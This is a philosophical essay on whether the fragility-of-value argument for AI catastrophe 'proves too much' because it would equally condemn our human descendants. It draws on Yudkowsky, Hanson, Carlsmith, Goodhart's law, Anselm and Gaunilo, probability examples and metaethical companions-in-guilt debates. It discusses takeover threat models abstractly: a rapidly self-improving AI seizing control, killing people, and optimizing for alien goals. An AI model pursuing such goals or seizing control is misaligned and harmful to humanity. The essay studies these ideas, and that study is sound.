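# Companions in Guilt and Proving Too Much: Does the Case for AI Risk Also Condemn Our Descendants?

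## The argument from fragile values and the objection about our descendants

Some researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe argue, in part, that a future controlled by machines whose goals differ from ours will contain almost nothing worth having. Critics answer that human values change too. Our descendants may come to care about very different things, and if a difference in values is enough to ruin the future, then humans will ruin it even without AI. People who accept the argument about AI seldom believe this about their great-grandchildren, so, the critics say, the argument proves too much.

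A complaint of this form is a *parity objection*, an objection that an argument, if good, would equally support a second conclusion that its defender rejects. The argument under attack is the *target argument*, and the argument of the same form for the rejected conclusion is the *parallel argument*. Defenders of morality use a close relative of this move in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether anything makes moral judgements true. In their *companions-in-guilt argument*, they show that claims we all accept share the feature that sceptics hold against moral claims. The possible replies are much the same in both debates, and metaethicists have worked them out in more detail.

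### Yudkowsky's thesis

The claim about values comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Value is Fragile*, he held that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

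His best-known example is boredom. Suppose a mind's goals include everything people value except the desire to avoid repetition. It would work out the best single experience it could have and replay it until the end of time, in every part of the universe it could reach. Even if each replay were superb, anyone who thinks a good future has new things in it would consider the result a waste.

Yudkowsky adds two more minds of this sort. One values the feelings that people enjoy but does not care what the feelings are about, so it feels as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he admits he does not quite know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one possible omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. In a companion essay,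 *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might even want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those few. This leaves a good deal of room for change, since people could overturn their religion, family life and politics several times over and keep all three qualities.

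Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a mind to find endless repetition pointless and change its goals, because the human distaste for repetition is a particular product of evolution. Most possible goal-driven agents would explore only as long as it served their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. An agent that wants only paperclips, his stock example, would not see its lack of other values as a defect. He mostly asserts these claims rather than proving them. He says the full defence takes up three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, which he asks the reader to take as given.

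Yudkowsky says openly that the future he fears is worthless by human standards. His picture of a good future is a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures we could not understand. But he thinks a taste for strangeness and variety is itself a human value, and that a universe in which nobody holds it will not produce strange and wonderful things by accident. In the comments on the original post, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read the whole series and still disagreed, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that we call evolution's path fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us.

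### What strong optimization adds

Each of the three minds lacks something specific and large. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that readers of Yudkowsky easily draw a broader lesson, that extreme optimization for even slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless outcomes. He looked for a formal argument for this lesson, and the closest he found was *extremal Goodhart*.

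Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways this happens. In the extremal kind, a measure correlates with what we value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, height correlates with skill at basketball, so a coach who picked players by height alone would do well for a while. But if he searched hard enough, he would end up picking Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

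Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, later described two ways the collapse can happen. The observer may have learned a rule that leaves out factors that are too small to notice in ordinary cases but very large in extreme ones. Or the relation may change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge that is accurate in normal weather reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

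Carlsmith applies this to values. The slightly wrong values are the measure, and the right ones are what we care about. In the situations people ordinarily meet, the two rank outcomes in much the same order. A powerful optimizer searches a vastly larger range, in the limit every arrangement of matter it can bring about, and over that range the rankings no longer agree. An outcome's top score on the wrong values is then no evidence of how it scores on the right ones. We should expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth nothing to us.

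Carlsmith does not call this argument airtight; someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect in systems that learn from rewards, where the law predicts that optimizing an imperfect measure past some critical point makes results worse on the true objective. Those results could still be far from worthless, so a defender also has to show that the agreement disappears entirely, leaving only chance, which is the least supported step in the argument.

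The broader lesson, called the *fragility claim*, is that if agents whose values differ from ours steer the future with strong optimization, the result will have almost no value by our lights. "Our lights" means the values that people now alive would hold on reflection, which may differ from the opinions they express today.

### Two arguments of the same form

With the fragility claim as its first premise, the target argument runs as follows.

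1. If agents whose values differ from ours steer the future with strong optimization, the result has almost no value by our lights.
2. By default, advanced AI systems will have values that differ from ours.
3. By default, those systems will steer the future with strong optimization.
4. So, by default, the future will have almost no value by our lights.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend the second premise at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose release MIRI (2025) announced in September 2025. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases their reasoning: we can infer little from the process that forms a mind about what that mind will want outside the conditions that formed it. For example, it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception. The third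 premise rests on a scenario, known as "foom", in which one system improves itself very quickly, overtakes everybody else and then reorders the accessible universe as it likes.

The parallel argument has the same first premise.

1. If agents whose values differ from ours steer the future with strong optimization, the result has almost no value by our lights.
2. By default, our human descendants will have values that differ from ours.
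3. By default, those descendants will steer the future with strong optimization.
4. So, by default, the future will have almost no value by our lights.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises of either must accept its conclusion. The two share premise 1, so anyone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second must dispute premise 2 or 3 of the second.

### Hanson's argument from cultural change

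Hanson made the case for the second premise of the parallel argument in 2023. He set AI aside and assumed three things: that human beings are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown; that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change; and that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold within the next century or so, as past trends and our best theories suggest. He concluded that our descendants will soon have very different cultures, values, beliefs and behaviour. They will be "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for machines with the wrong goals. If the change comes fast enough, he argued, some of these people will be alive at the same time as us, more powerful than us and in conflict with us. Hanson imagined a world that goes through as much cultural change in a decade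 as ours would in a thousand years at present rates.

He was not predicting doom. He thinks change has so far been good on the whole, and he worries that people who see the future clearly will vote to stop it. In another essay of the same month, which Arjun Panickssery (2023) excerpted, he allowed that a halt to open-ended social change "may be a proposal worth considering", but said that AI was not the fundamental problem. He put the chance of foom at much less than one percent. He conceded that a foom would differ from ordinary cultural change in how the successors come into being, in its speed and in leaving a single agent in charge, but still found the two scenarios close. When he asked his Twitter followers, most worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. They presumed that humans would still share many more of our values, but by his account they could not say much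 about why.

Two of Hanson's three assumptions describe the past, and the third is a forecast. Even someone who grants all three has to extrapolate, because nothing in the historical record shows that values would keep pace with an economy changing fifty times faster while children presumably still took about as long to grow up. The assumptions also don't establish which values would change. A culture can change almost beyond recognition and still consist of conscious people who care about one another and dislike monotony. So the argument makes large differences in values likely but doesn't show that they would be ruinous. Hanson's assumptions also do not support the third premise, that our descendants will optimize strongly, unless having great economic and technological power amounts to optimizing strongly.

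The parallel argument uses "descendants" in the everyday sense, to mean the human beings who come after us. Hanson uses the word more broadly. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he called future AIs "literally our descendants". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he explains that he takes the term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, where it covers anything that inherits features from an earlier thing, through DNA or culture. If the parallel argument used the word in this broader sense, it would partly repeat the target argument.

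Hanson returned to the subject on the day he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that their arguments "prove way too much", since their structure applies to any descendants whom training or natural selection has changed. This parallel differs somewhat from his 2023 one because it starts from how little we can predict about any mind that has left the conditions in which it formed, rather than from how fast cultures change. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would dismiss both arguments because they think culture is a minor influence compared with DNA.

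### Whether change is drift, and whether anyone dies

A change of values is not always a loss by the standards of those who came before. Hanson likes to point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith agrees, but replies that nearly everybody is glad to have the values they ended up with, and that even a future population devoted to maximizing suffering would be glad of theirs. He thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. On one traditional view, they would. If someone could sit down with Aristotle and explain why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

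Hanson cannot make much use of that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He attributes the change to competition, contingency and economic and technological pressure. Such change is called *value drift*, meaning change in what people or other agents value that does not come from reflection they would endorse. Only drift counts for the parallel argument. If our great-great-grandchildren disagree with us because they have thought harder about questions we also care about, their values do not differ from ours in the relevant sense. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by the present-day world once they had thought it over. A good part of the disagreement depends on how they would react, which nobody can test.

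Carlsmith also distinguishes two fears that discussions of AI tend to run together. The first is that AI systems will kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and the second is that they will go on to fill the future with things of no value. The fragility claim concerns only the second. Either could happen without the other, since distant descendants might build something dreary without harming anybody now alive, and a machine might kill us all and then create a civilization that we would have admired. Hanson mixes the two when he describes unaligned descendants who come into conflict with their elders and, in his 2025 post, changed descendants who kill any creatures weaker than themselves. Even a successful parity objection about worthless futures does not address the fear of being killed. Extending the objection to killing would require showing separately that future humans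 are about as likely to kill the generation before them as AI systems are to kill us.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute comes down to three claims, each of which many people find plausible on its own:

- The *fragility claim*: if agents whose values differ from ours steer the future with strong optimization, the result has almost no value by our lights.
- The *drift claim*: left to itself, human value change will put the future in the hands of descendants who meet the conditions of the fragility claim.
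- The *no-catastrophe claim*: a future run by our human descendants would not be almost worthless by our lights.

If the drift claim is true, our descendants will have values that differ from ours and will steer the future with strong optimization. If the fragility claim is also true, a future that such agents steer will have almost no value, so the no-catastrophe claim is false. Likewise, anyone who accepts the no-catastrophe claim and one of the other two must reject the remaining one.

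The three claims conflict even if none of them is certain. Someone who gives the fragility claim a probability of 90 percent and the drift claim 80 percent must give at least 70 percent to both being true, and so at most 30 percent to the no-catastrophe claim. The conflict does require "worthless" to be judged by the same standard throughout. If it means worthless to us in the first claim and worthless to our descendants in the third, all three can be true, but the third then means little more than that our descendants will like what they have made. Replying that we will prevent the drift would not help either, because anyone who plans to prevent it has already admitted that the future would go badly if we let things run.

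So there are three possible replies, one for each claim. The first is to give up the fragility claim, as Hanson does. He thinks joy and happiness are likely to be common among minds, and he doubts that we can learn nothing about later wants from prior training. Giving up this claim removes the target argument's main premise.

The second reply is to give up the no-catastrophe claim and accept that the human future is in danger as well. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares whether the future has value would then need to exert more control over it. He adds that this need not mean fixing today's opinions in place, since we would want to leave room for moral progress, but he is still uneasy about the idea.

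The third reply is to reject the drift claim. Anyone who gives this reply needs a *relevant difference*, a feature that only one case has and that explains why the argument applies to only one of them. The drift claim says that our descendants will differ from us in values and will also optimize strongly, so it fails if either part is false. Perhaps human beings who reflect end up with much the same values, and the differences we see around us are shallow. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Or perhaps our descendants' values will differ from ours, but no one among them will have the power to push the world to an extreme. People with clashing values have long lived together under laws, rivalries and divided power, without anyone having unlimited power to act on their values.

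The second part can fail for machines too. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that odd or slightly flawed motives are a serious problem in systems that pursue long-term goals and optimize for them extremely hard, and that developers need not build such systems. If he is right, premise 3 of the target argument depends on a choice that developers could decline to make.

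Some differences between AI and our descendants do not fit under either part. Suppose that our descendants hold different values and optimize strongly, but still produce a good future because their values depart from ours in harmless directions. Then the drift claim is true and the fragility claim is false. A defender of the target argument would have to narrow the fragility claim, perhaps to values that lack boredom, sympathy or consciousness, or to differences above a certain size. As Carlsmith points out, the argument from extremal Goodhart sets no obvious bound on how small a difference can be and still ruin the future. Some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, two of the outcomes on Yudkowsky's list of ruined futures. The unrestricted claim implies that, with sole control of the universe, these friends would be as dangerous as a paperclip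 maximizer, and so would anyone whose values have shifted a little since last year. The narrower claim would have to exclude these people, and a defender would then have to check whether it still applies to AI, since a limit loose enough to exclude our descendants might also exclude some machines.

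## What it shows when an argument proves too much

The standard example of a parity objection is aimed at Anselm of Canterbury's attempt to prove that God exists, in the *Proslogion* of 1078. Anselm defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He reasoned that even a person who denies that God exists understands those words, so the being exists at least in that person's understanding. But existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality, and this contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

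Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, and Anselm argued over the proof soon afterwards in *In Behalf of the Fool*. Gaunilo described a lost island that was richer and more excellent than any other land. By the proof's reasoning, the island exists in the understanding of anyone who hears the description. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so if the island existed only in the understanding, any real land would be more excellent, which contradicts the description. The island must therefore exist. Gaunilo wrote that if somebody seriously offered him this proof, he would not know which of them was the greater fool.

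He also argued that Anselm should show that such a being exists before drawing conclusions from its greatness. But the island is a problem for Anselm's proof even if that diagnosis is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* explains that an opponent should point to an invalid step or a false premise if he can, but that a successful parody is an adequate objection even if he can't. Bertrand Russell thought it much easier to be persuaded that proofs like Anselm's are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

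Anselm answered by claiming a relevant difference. He promised that if anyone could fit his reasoning to anything except the being than which a greater cannot be conceived, he would find the lost island and hand it over, "not to be lost again". Earlier in his reply, he gave a reason that would exclude islands. He argued that anything absent from some place or time can be conceived not to exist at all, and that the greatest conceivable being cannot be conceived not to exist.

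Alvin Plantinga, a modern defender of a related proof, has proposed another difference. He argues that knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything, but any island could be improved with more palm trees, so the phrase "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that more palm trees would eventually overcrowd the island. It adds that a critic could replace the island with the highest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum. So a difference that defeats one version of a parallel argument may not defeat another. If a defender of the AI argument replies that our great-grandchildren will have human brains, a critic can ask about descendants who have redesigned their brains.

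### Three readings of the charge

Nineteenth-century handbooks of logic and rhetoric treated proving too much as related to *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi quotes several of these handbooks and finds their accounts incomplete, because someone who says an argument proves too much may mean that it has a false premise, that its premises give inconclusive support, or that its form is invalid.

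Applied to the AI argument, the false-premise reading runs like this:

1. Suppose that the target argument is valid.
2. The parallel argument has the same form, so it is valid too.
3. Its conclusion, that a future left to our descendants will have almost no value, is false.
4. So at least one premise of the parallel argument is false.
5. So at least one premise of the target argument is false as well.

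This reading suits the case because both arguments are valid, so a false conclusion would have to come from a false premise. But step 5 does not follow from step 4, although Mizrahi presents it as holding for any two arguments of the same form. For example, all fish have gills and a trout is a fish, so a trout has gills. Replacing "trout" with "whale" gives an argument of the same form with a false conclusion, but the trout argument is still sound, because the false premise is that a whale is a fish.

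To get from step 4 to step 5, a critic has to add that the two arguments share the false premise, or that the target argument's version of it is no better. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, a set of university course notes, makes this addition explicit. It restates Gaunilo's objection as an argument whose first premise, which it calls the key claim, is that if Anselm's proof is any good, there is an equally good proof that the island exists.

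The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests that claim for Anselm's proof by comparing the premises in pairs, and finds no pair in which atheists and agnostics would accept the premise about God but reject the one about the island. The AI argument, by contrast, shares only premise 1 with the argument about descendants, and someone could reasonably believe either of the other premises about machines but doubt it about people. Gaunilo's objection was therefore in a stronger position than Hanson's, because Hanson still has to show that neither of those pairs contains a difference that matters.

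On the inconclusive-support reading, the charge is weaker. Mizrahi assumes that the target argument gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe its conclusion. The parallel argument gives the same sort of reason to believe something implausible. He infers that the target argument's support is inconclusive, and calls the parallel argument a defeater. As he states it, the inference adds almost nothing, since he already assumed that the reasons were not conclusive. It must be meant to show that they are weaker than they looked, and we need degrees of belief to say how much weaker.

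In spirit, though, this reading fits the AI debate better than the false-premise reading does. Our belief that our descendants will make a good future is a very long-range forecast, so we don't know it in the way we know that no perfect island exists. The case for the fragility claim is also a matter of degree, since it depends on a few imagined minds and an incomplete argument from extremal Goodhart. If such considerations count equally against our descendants, and we find that result hard to believe, we should trust the considerations less, but we need not conclude that any premise is definitely false.

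On the invalid-form reading, a critic grants the premises of both arguments, rejects the conclusion of the parallel argument and infers that the form they share is invalid. This is a serious possibility for Anselm's proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the proof in seven lines and says it is not clear how the last follows from the others. The AI argument has no such gap, and nobody in the debate disputes the inference. A critic who adopted this reading would also have to grant that our descendants will have alien values and optimize strongly, the premises people most want to question.

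The argument is valid if "by default" means "unless somebody prevents it", but not strictly valid if it means "probably", because two premises that are each probably true can lead to a conclusion that probably isn't. If two independent premises each have a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 0.49. This is a weakness in how much the premises support the conclusion, so it belongs under the inconclusive-support reading.

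### An argument can fail and its conclusion still be true

Gaunilo thought Anselm had given a bad proof of a true conclusion. In the same reply, he wrote that he understood "without any doubt" that God exists and could not fail to exist. He praised the rest of Anselm's book and asked only for stronger arguments in its opening chapters.

Some writers have confused refuting an argument with refuting its conclusion. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1850), one of the handbooks Mizrahi quotes, Henry Coppée writes that when an argument also proves something absurd, "the first conclusion is invalidated". This is a mistake, because the absurd result undermines only the argument. Another of the handbooks, from 1879, repeats the more careful maxim that he who proves too much proves nothing.

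Scott Alexander praised the tactic in *Proving Too Much*, a 2013 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, and his first example shows the same limit. Suppose someone says you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. You can answer that it is equally impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so by the same reasoning you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either. This answer refutes that argument against atheism, but it gives no reason to think that God does not exist.

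In *Good and Real*, which Gwern quotes at length in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes between countering an argument and invalidating it. To *counter* an argument is to give another argument for the opposite conclusion, while to *invalidate* it is to show that a step does not follow or that a premise is false. Drescher points out that the conclusion of an invalidated argument may still be true for other reasons, so a full rebuttal of a false conclusion has to both invalidate the argument for it and counter it.

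Hanson's doubts about foom attack premise 3, so they are an attempt to invalidate the target argument. His view that joy is likely to be common among minds is a counter, because it gives a reason to expect a future with some value in it. His parity objection is neither, because it gives no reason to expect a good future under AI and doesn't identify which premise is at fault. Even if it succeeds completely, someone may still expect a catastrophe from AI on other grounds.

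Alexander likes the charge because it is fast. In a timed debate, he says, an argument can succeed if your opponent can't disprove it in the minutes available. A parallel case can refute such an argument in seconds, without anyone having to sort through its concepts. Commenters on Slate Star Codex saw drawbacks. One noted that the charge shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. Another complained that the right answer is often a subtle distinction between the two cases, which an audience will automatically take for motivated reasoning. A defender who says that AI systems differ from our descendants is bound to look a little as if he were making an exception to save his conclusion. But anyone who defends the trout argument by saying that whales are not fish is also drawing a distinction, and he is right, so we have to judge the proposed difference on its merits.

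### One person's refutation is another's proof

The charge of proving too much works only on someone who rejects the second conclusion. The definition in an 1857 handbook that Mizrahi quotes requires that neither party admit the further points to be true. A defender of the AI argument who agrees that the human future is in danger too can keep his argument and accept this as a second application of his premise.

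People can take an argument in two directions, which logicians call *modus ponens* and *modus tollens*. Both start by accepting that if A is true then B is true. In *modus ponens*, we also accept A and conclude B. In *modus tollens*, we reject B and conclude that A is false. *One person’s modus ponens…* (Zach 2014) gives an example from the mathematician Julia Robinson, who had scarlet fever when she was nine and wanted a bicycle more than anything. Her father promised her one when she got well. He meant her to look forward to recovering, but she took it to mean that she was not going to get well.

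In the AI debate, the shared conditional is that if the fragility and drift claims are both true, the future our descendants make will be almost worthless. One person accepts both claims and worries about his descendants. Another is sure that her descendants will do well enough, and concludes that at least one of the claims is false. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, shows that there are no purely logical grounds for favoring either person's inference. Each can rewrite "if A, then B" as the equivalent "if not B, then not A", which turns one pattern of inference into the other.

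The problem remains under uncertainty, because both inferences have probabilistic versions. A person who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the fragility and drift claims taken together can assign at most 0.1 to the no-catastrophe claim, and the same limit applies in reverse. Williamson worries most about a bystander who has no opinion yet and hears both arguments. She learns that at least one of the claims is false, but to find out which, she needs evidence that supports one of them and that both sides can examine.

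Some people are justified in refusing to give up a conclusion. The philosopher G. E. Moore said he was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise in a sceptic's argument that he could not know it, so he rejected the premises. Gwern thinks this kind of reversal is often correct, but warns that it can excuse fanaticism, since anyone sure enough of a belief can dismiss any objection to it.

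Some conclusions that experts found absurd have turned out to be true. The mathematician Siméon Poisson deduced from Augustin Fresnel's theory of light that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow, and offered this as a refutation of the theory. Fresnel's ally François Arago looked for the spot and found it. When Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar calculated that white dwarf stars have a maximum mass, the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought the consequences for heavier stars so absurd that they nearly refuted the formula behind them. Chandrasekhar later won a Nobel Prize. Confidence that our descendants will make a good future seems closer to Eddington's confidence about stars than to Moore's about his hand, and nobody can settle the question by observation, as Arago did.

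A person who keeps the no-catastrophe claim still has to choose between the other two. Drescher compares a paradox to adding a table of numbers by rows and then by columns and getting different totals. The mismatch shows that there is a mistake but not where it is, and adding the rows again will not help. Gwern connects this with the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, according to which an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction does not single out the false one. The method that *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) examines is more informative because the parallel argument clearly displays the flaw, whereas with our descendants we can see only that the conclusion looks wrong.

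### A worked example in degrees of belief

Probabilities can show how much the objection should change the views of someone who is unsure about each of the three claims. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

An optimist about the human future who has never noticed that the three claims conflict might give the fragility claim a probability of 0.8, the drift claim 0.7 and the no-catastrophe claim 0.9. If she treats them as independent, she gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504, to all three being true. When she hears the parity objection and sees that they cannot all be true, she learns that she has given a probability of just over half to something impossible.

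The usual correction is to condition on the new information. She sets the probability of the impossible combination, 0.504, to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.496, so that they add up to 1. The fragility claim had a probability of 0.8, of which 0.504 came from the impossible combination. That leaves 0.296, and dividing it by 0.496 gives about 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.40 for the drift claim and 0.80 for the no-catastrophe claim.

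A doubter starts with the same 0.8 and 0.7 but gives the no-catastrophe claim a probability of only 0.5. The impossible combination then has a probability of 0.28, so he has less to correct.

| | Optimist before | Optimist after | Doubter before | Doubter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility claim | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Drift claim | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| No-catastrophe claim | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
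| Support for catastrophe from the AI argument | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

In the first three rows, the new odds on each claim equal the old odds times the probability that the other two claims are not both true. The optimist gave a probability of 0.63 to the drift and no-catastrophe claims both being true, so she multiplies her odds on the fragility claim by 0.37, and they fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The odds on a claim therefore fall by a larger factor when a person is more confident that the other two are both true.

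The last row assumes that both people give a probability of 0.6 to AI meeting the conditions of the fragility claim, and that this probability is independent of the rest and unchanged by the objection. Before the objection, the chance that all the target argument's premises are true is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Afterwards it is about 0.36 for the optimist and 0.43 for the doubter, so the argument gives the optimist a quarter less support than before and the doubter about a tenth less. A worthless future could also come about in other ways, so these figures are not its whole probability.

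The two also lean towards different replies to the same objection. The optimist gives a probability of about 0.44 to the drift claim alone being false, 0.25 to the fragility claim alone, 0.11 to the no-catastrophe claim alone, and the remaining 0.20 to more than one of them being false, so she looks for a difference between AI and our descendants. The doubter gives 0.39 to the no-catastrophe claim alone being false, 0.17 to the drift claim alone, and 0.10 to the fragility claim alone, so he worries about our descendants.

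### What the example assumes

These results depend heavily on independence, and real opinions about the future are seldom independent. Many people who accept the no-catastrophe claim about our descendants probably do so because they already doubt one of the other two claims, thinking either that human values will not change very much or that moderate changes do little harm. People who reason this way never placed much confidence in the impossible combination, so they have little to learn from the objection.

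Suppose the doubter had always believed that exactly one of the three claims was false, and gave 0.5 to its being the no-catastrophe claim, 0.3 to the drift claim and 0.2 to the fragility claim. His probabilities would still be 0.8 for the fragility claim, 0.7 for the drift claim and 0.5 for the no-catastrophe claim. But they would already be consistent, so the objection would give him no reason to revise anything, and the figure for the AI argument would stay at 0.48.

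The optimist cannot escape in this way. At most two of the claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, but hers add up to 2.4. She has to lower them by at least 0.4 in total. She could consistently take all of it from the drift claim, which would fall to 0.3 and leave the AI argument's support at 0.48. If she took it all from the fragility claim instead, that claim would fall to 0.4 and the support to 0.24. The figure of 0.36 is halfway between these because treating the claims as independent spreads the reduction among them. That is reasonable for someone with no idea which claim is wrong, but evidence about any one of them could easily matter more than the objection.

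The last row also assumes that the optimist can become less confident in the drift claim without changing the 0.6 for AI. If her reason for doubting the claim also applies to machines, she would have to lower the 0.6 too.

### Narrowing the fragility claim

So far the optimist has only been able to change how strongly she believes the fragility claim. She could also narrow it to agents who lack at least one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness. We value all three, so any agent that lacks one differs from us. The narrower claim therefore follows from the original and must be at least as probable. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.85.

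The drift claim has to change too, because the parallel argument now works only if our descendants lose one of those three qualities. That is much harder to believe than the claim that their values will differ from ours. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.2 and keeps 0.9 for the no-catastrophe claim. The revised claims still cannot all be true, but she had given only about 0.15 probability to their all being true. Ruling out that combination lowers her probability for the narrower fragility claim only from 0.85 to 0.82. The parity objection is now weak because the parallel argument depends on a premise she already thought unlikely.

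Whether the AI argument still holds up depends on how the 0.6 changes. Lacking sympathy, boredom or consciousness is a more specific condition than having values that differ from ours, so its probability can be at most 0.6. If it is 0.5, the argument's support is about 0.41, up from 0.36 when the optimist kept the broad claim. The break-even point is about 0.44. If she thinks AI systems are less likely than that to meet the narrower conditions, the change leaves the argument with less support than before.

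A defender who narrows the claim therefore has to predict which values AI systems will lack, not just that their values will differ from ours. The defender also needs a reason to object to the lack of those particular values, other than that this exempts our descendants from the argument.

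## Companions in guilt in the debate over moral facts

Defenders of moral facts have been making a parity objection of their own for decades. Cowie and Rowland (2020) open *Introduction*, the first chapter of a collection on the subject, with a toy example. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people have disagreed about morality so widely and for so long. People also disagree about the age of the earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-earth creationists at about 6,000, and neither side is about to give in. Yet both sides think the earth has some definite age, so disagreement alone can't show there are no facts to disagree about. Geology is morality's companion here because it has the same feature the sceptic holds against morality, but nobody rejects geological facts because of it.

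### Mackie's argument and his answer to the objection

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) brought the phrase "companions in guilt" into this debate. Philosophers usually treat the book as the founding statement of *moral error theory*, the view that we try to state facts when we make moral judgements, but there are no moral facts. An error theorist thinks of "stealing is wrong" roughly as most of us think of "she is a witch". The speaker means to describe the world, but nothing in the world fits the description.

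The usual argument for the theory has two steps. The first is about what moral judgements commit us to. If two people see a child drowning, both have a moral reason to help, whatever they happen to want. Philosophers call such a reason *categorical*. A *hypothetical* reason, by contrast, depends on a person's desires, aims or role. In an example from Cosker-Rowland (2013), in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, you have a reason to buy blueberry muffins only if you like them. (Cosker-Rowland is the Rowland of the 2020 collection.)

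The second step is that there are no categorical reasons. Mackie thought that objective values would have to be "of a very strange sort, utterly different from anything else in the universe" (quoted on the study site Philosophy A Level). They would be features of the world that direct us to act whether or not we care about them, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Another error theorist, Richard Garner, complained that it is "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander", and that the only demanders we can find are human interests and conventions.

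Ridge, in *Reinventing Ethics*, calls this the orthodox reading of Mackie. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes it and argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind. The later debate is about the argument philosophers have taken from his book, and it would matter even if he had not meant it that way.

Mackie anticipated the parity objection. He advised his opponents "to look for companions in guilt" rather than evade the charge of strangeness, and gave an example from the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price. Price had argued that if all our ideas come from experience, as Locke and Hume believed, then moral ideas are not the only ones that are hard to account for. A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare lists the others, including number, identity, substance, necessity and causation.

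Mackie thought this an important objection. He said the only adequate answer would be to explain all of these ideas in terms of experience, which he did not attempt in the book. He believed that most of them could be explained this way, so he denied that most of the companions were really like morality. If a few supposed necessities or essences could not be explained in this way, he was ready to reject them along with objective values. An empiricist can easily give up metaphysical essences, but numbers and causes would be a much greater loss, and Mackie offered little more than his confidence that he could keep them.

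### The search for a companion nobody would give up

In the 1980s and 1990s, the most popular companion was colour. John McDowell argued that values, like colours, depend partly on how we respond to things. Judgements about colour are still not arbitrary, since roses are not blue just because someone thinks they are, and perhaps moral judgements can be correct in the same way. Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright found the analogy strained. One difficulty is that colours don't give anyone reasons. Mackie's complaint was about things that do, so it would stand even if colours were unproblematic.

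Mathematics is a much older companion. In the eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke compared a person who denies that we should save an innocent life with one who understands geometry and denies its most obvious truths. The comparison helps most with the worry that we could not find out about moral facts, because they seem to have no location and no effects. The same worry arises about numbers. But science apparently cannot do without mathematics, which gives us an indirect reason to believe in numbers, and we seem to have no similar reason to believe in moral facts.

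A companion also has to be something the error theorist would hate to lose. Guy Fletcher has proposed prudence, since arguments like Mackie's would also show that nothing is ever good for us and that we have no reason to look after our future health. Most people would find that hard to accept. Wouter Kalf, who defends error theory, thinks he could accept it, because someone who gives up prudential facts can still argue for their views. It is less clear that someone who gives up reasons for belief could still argue for anything, which is largely why recent writers have preferred those reasons as the companion.

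### The argument from reasons for belief

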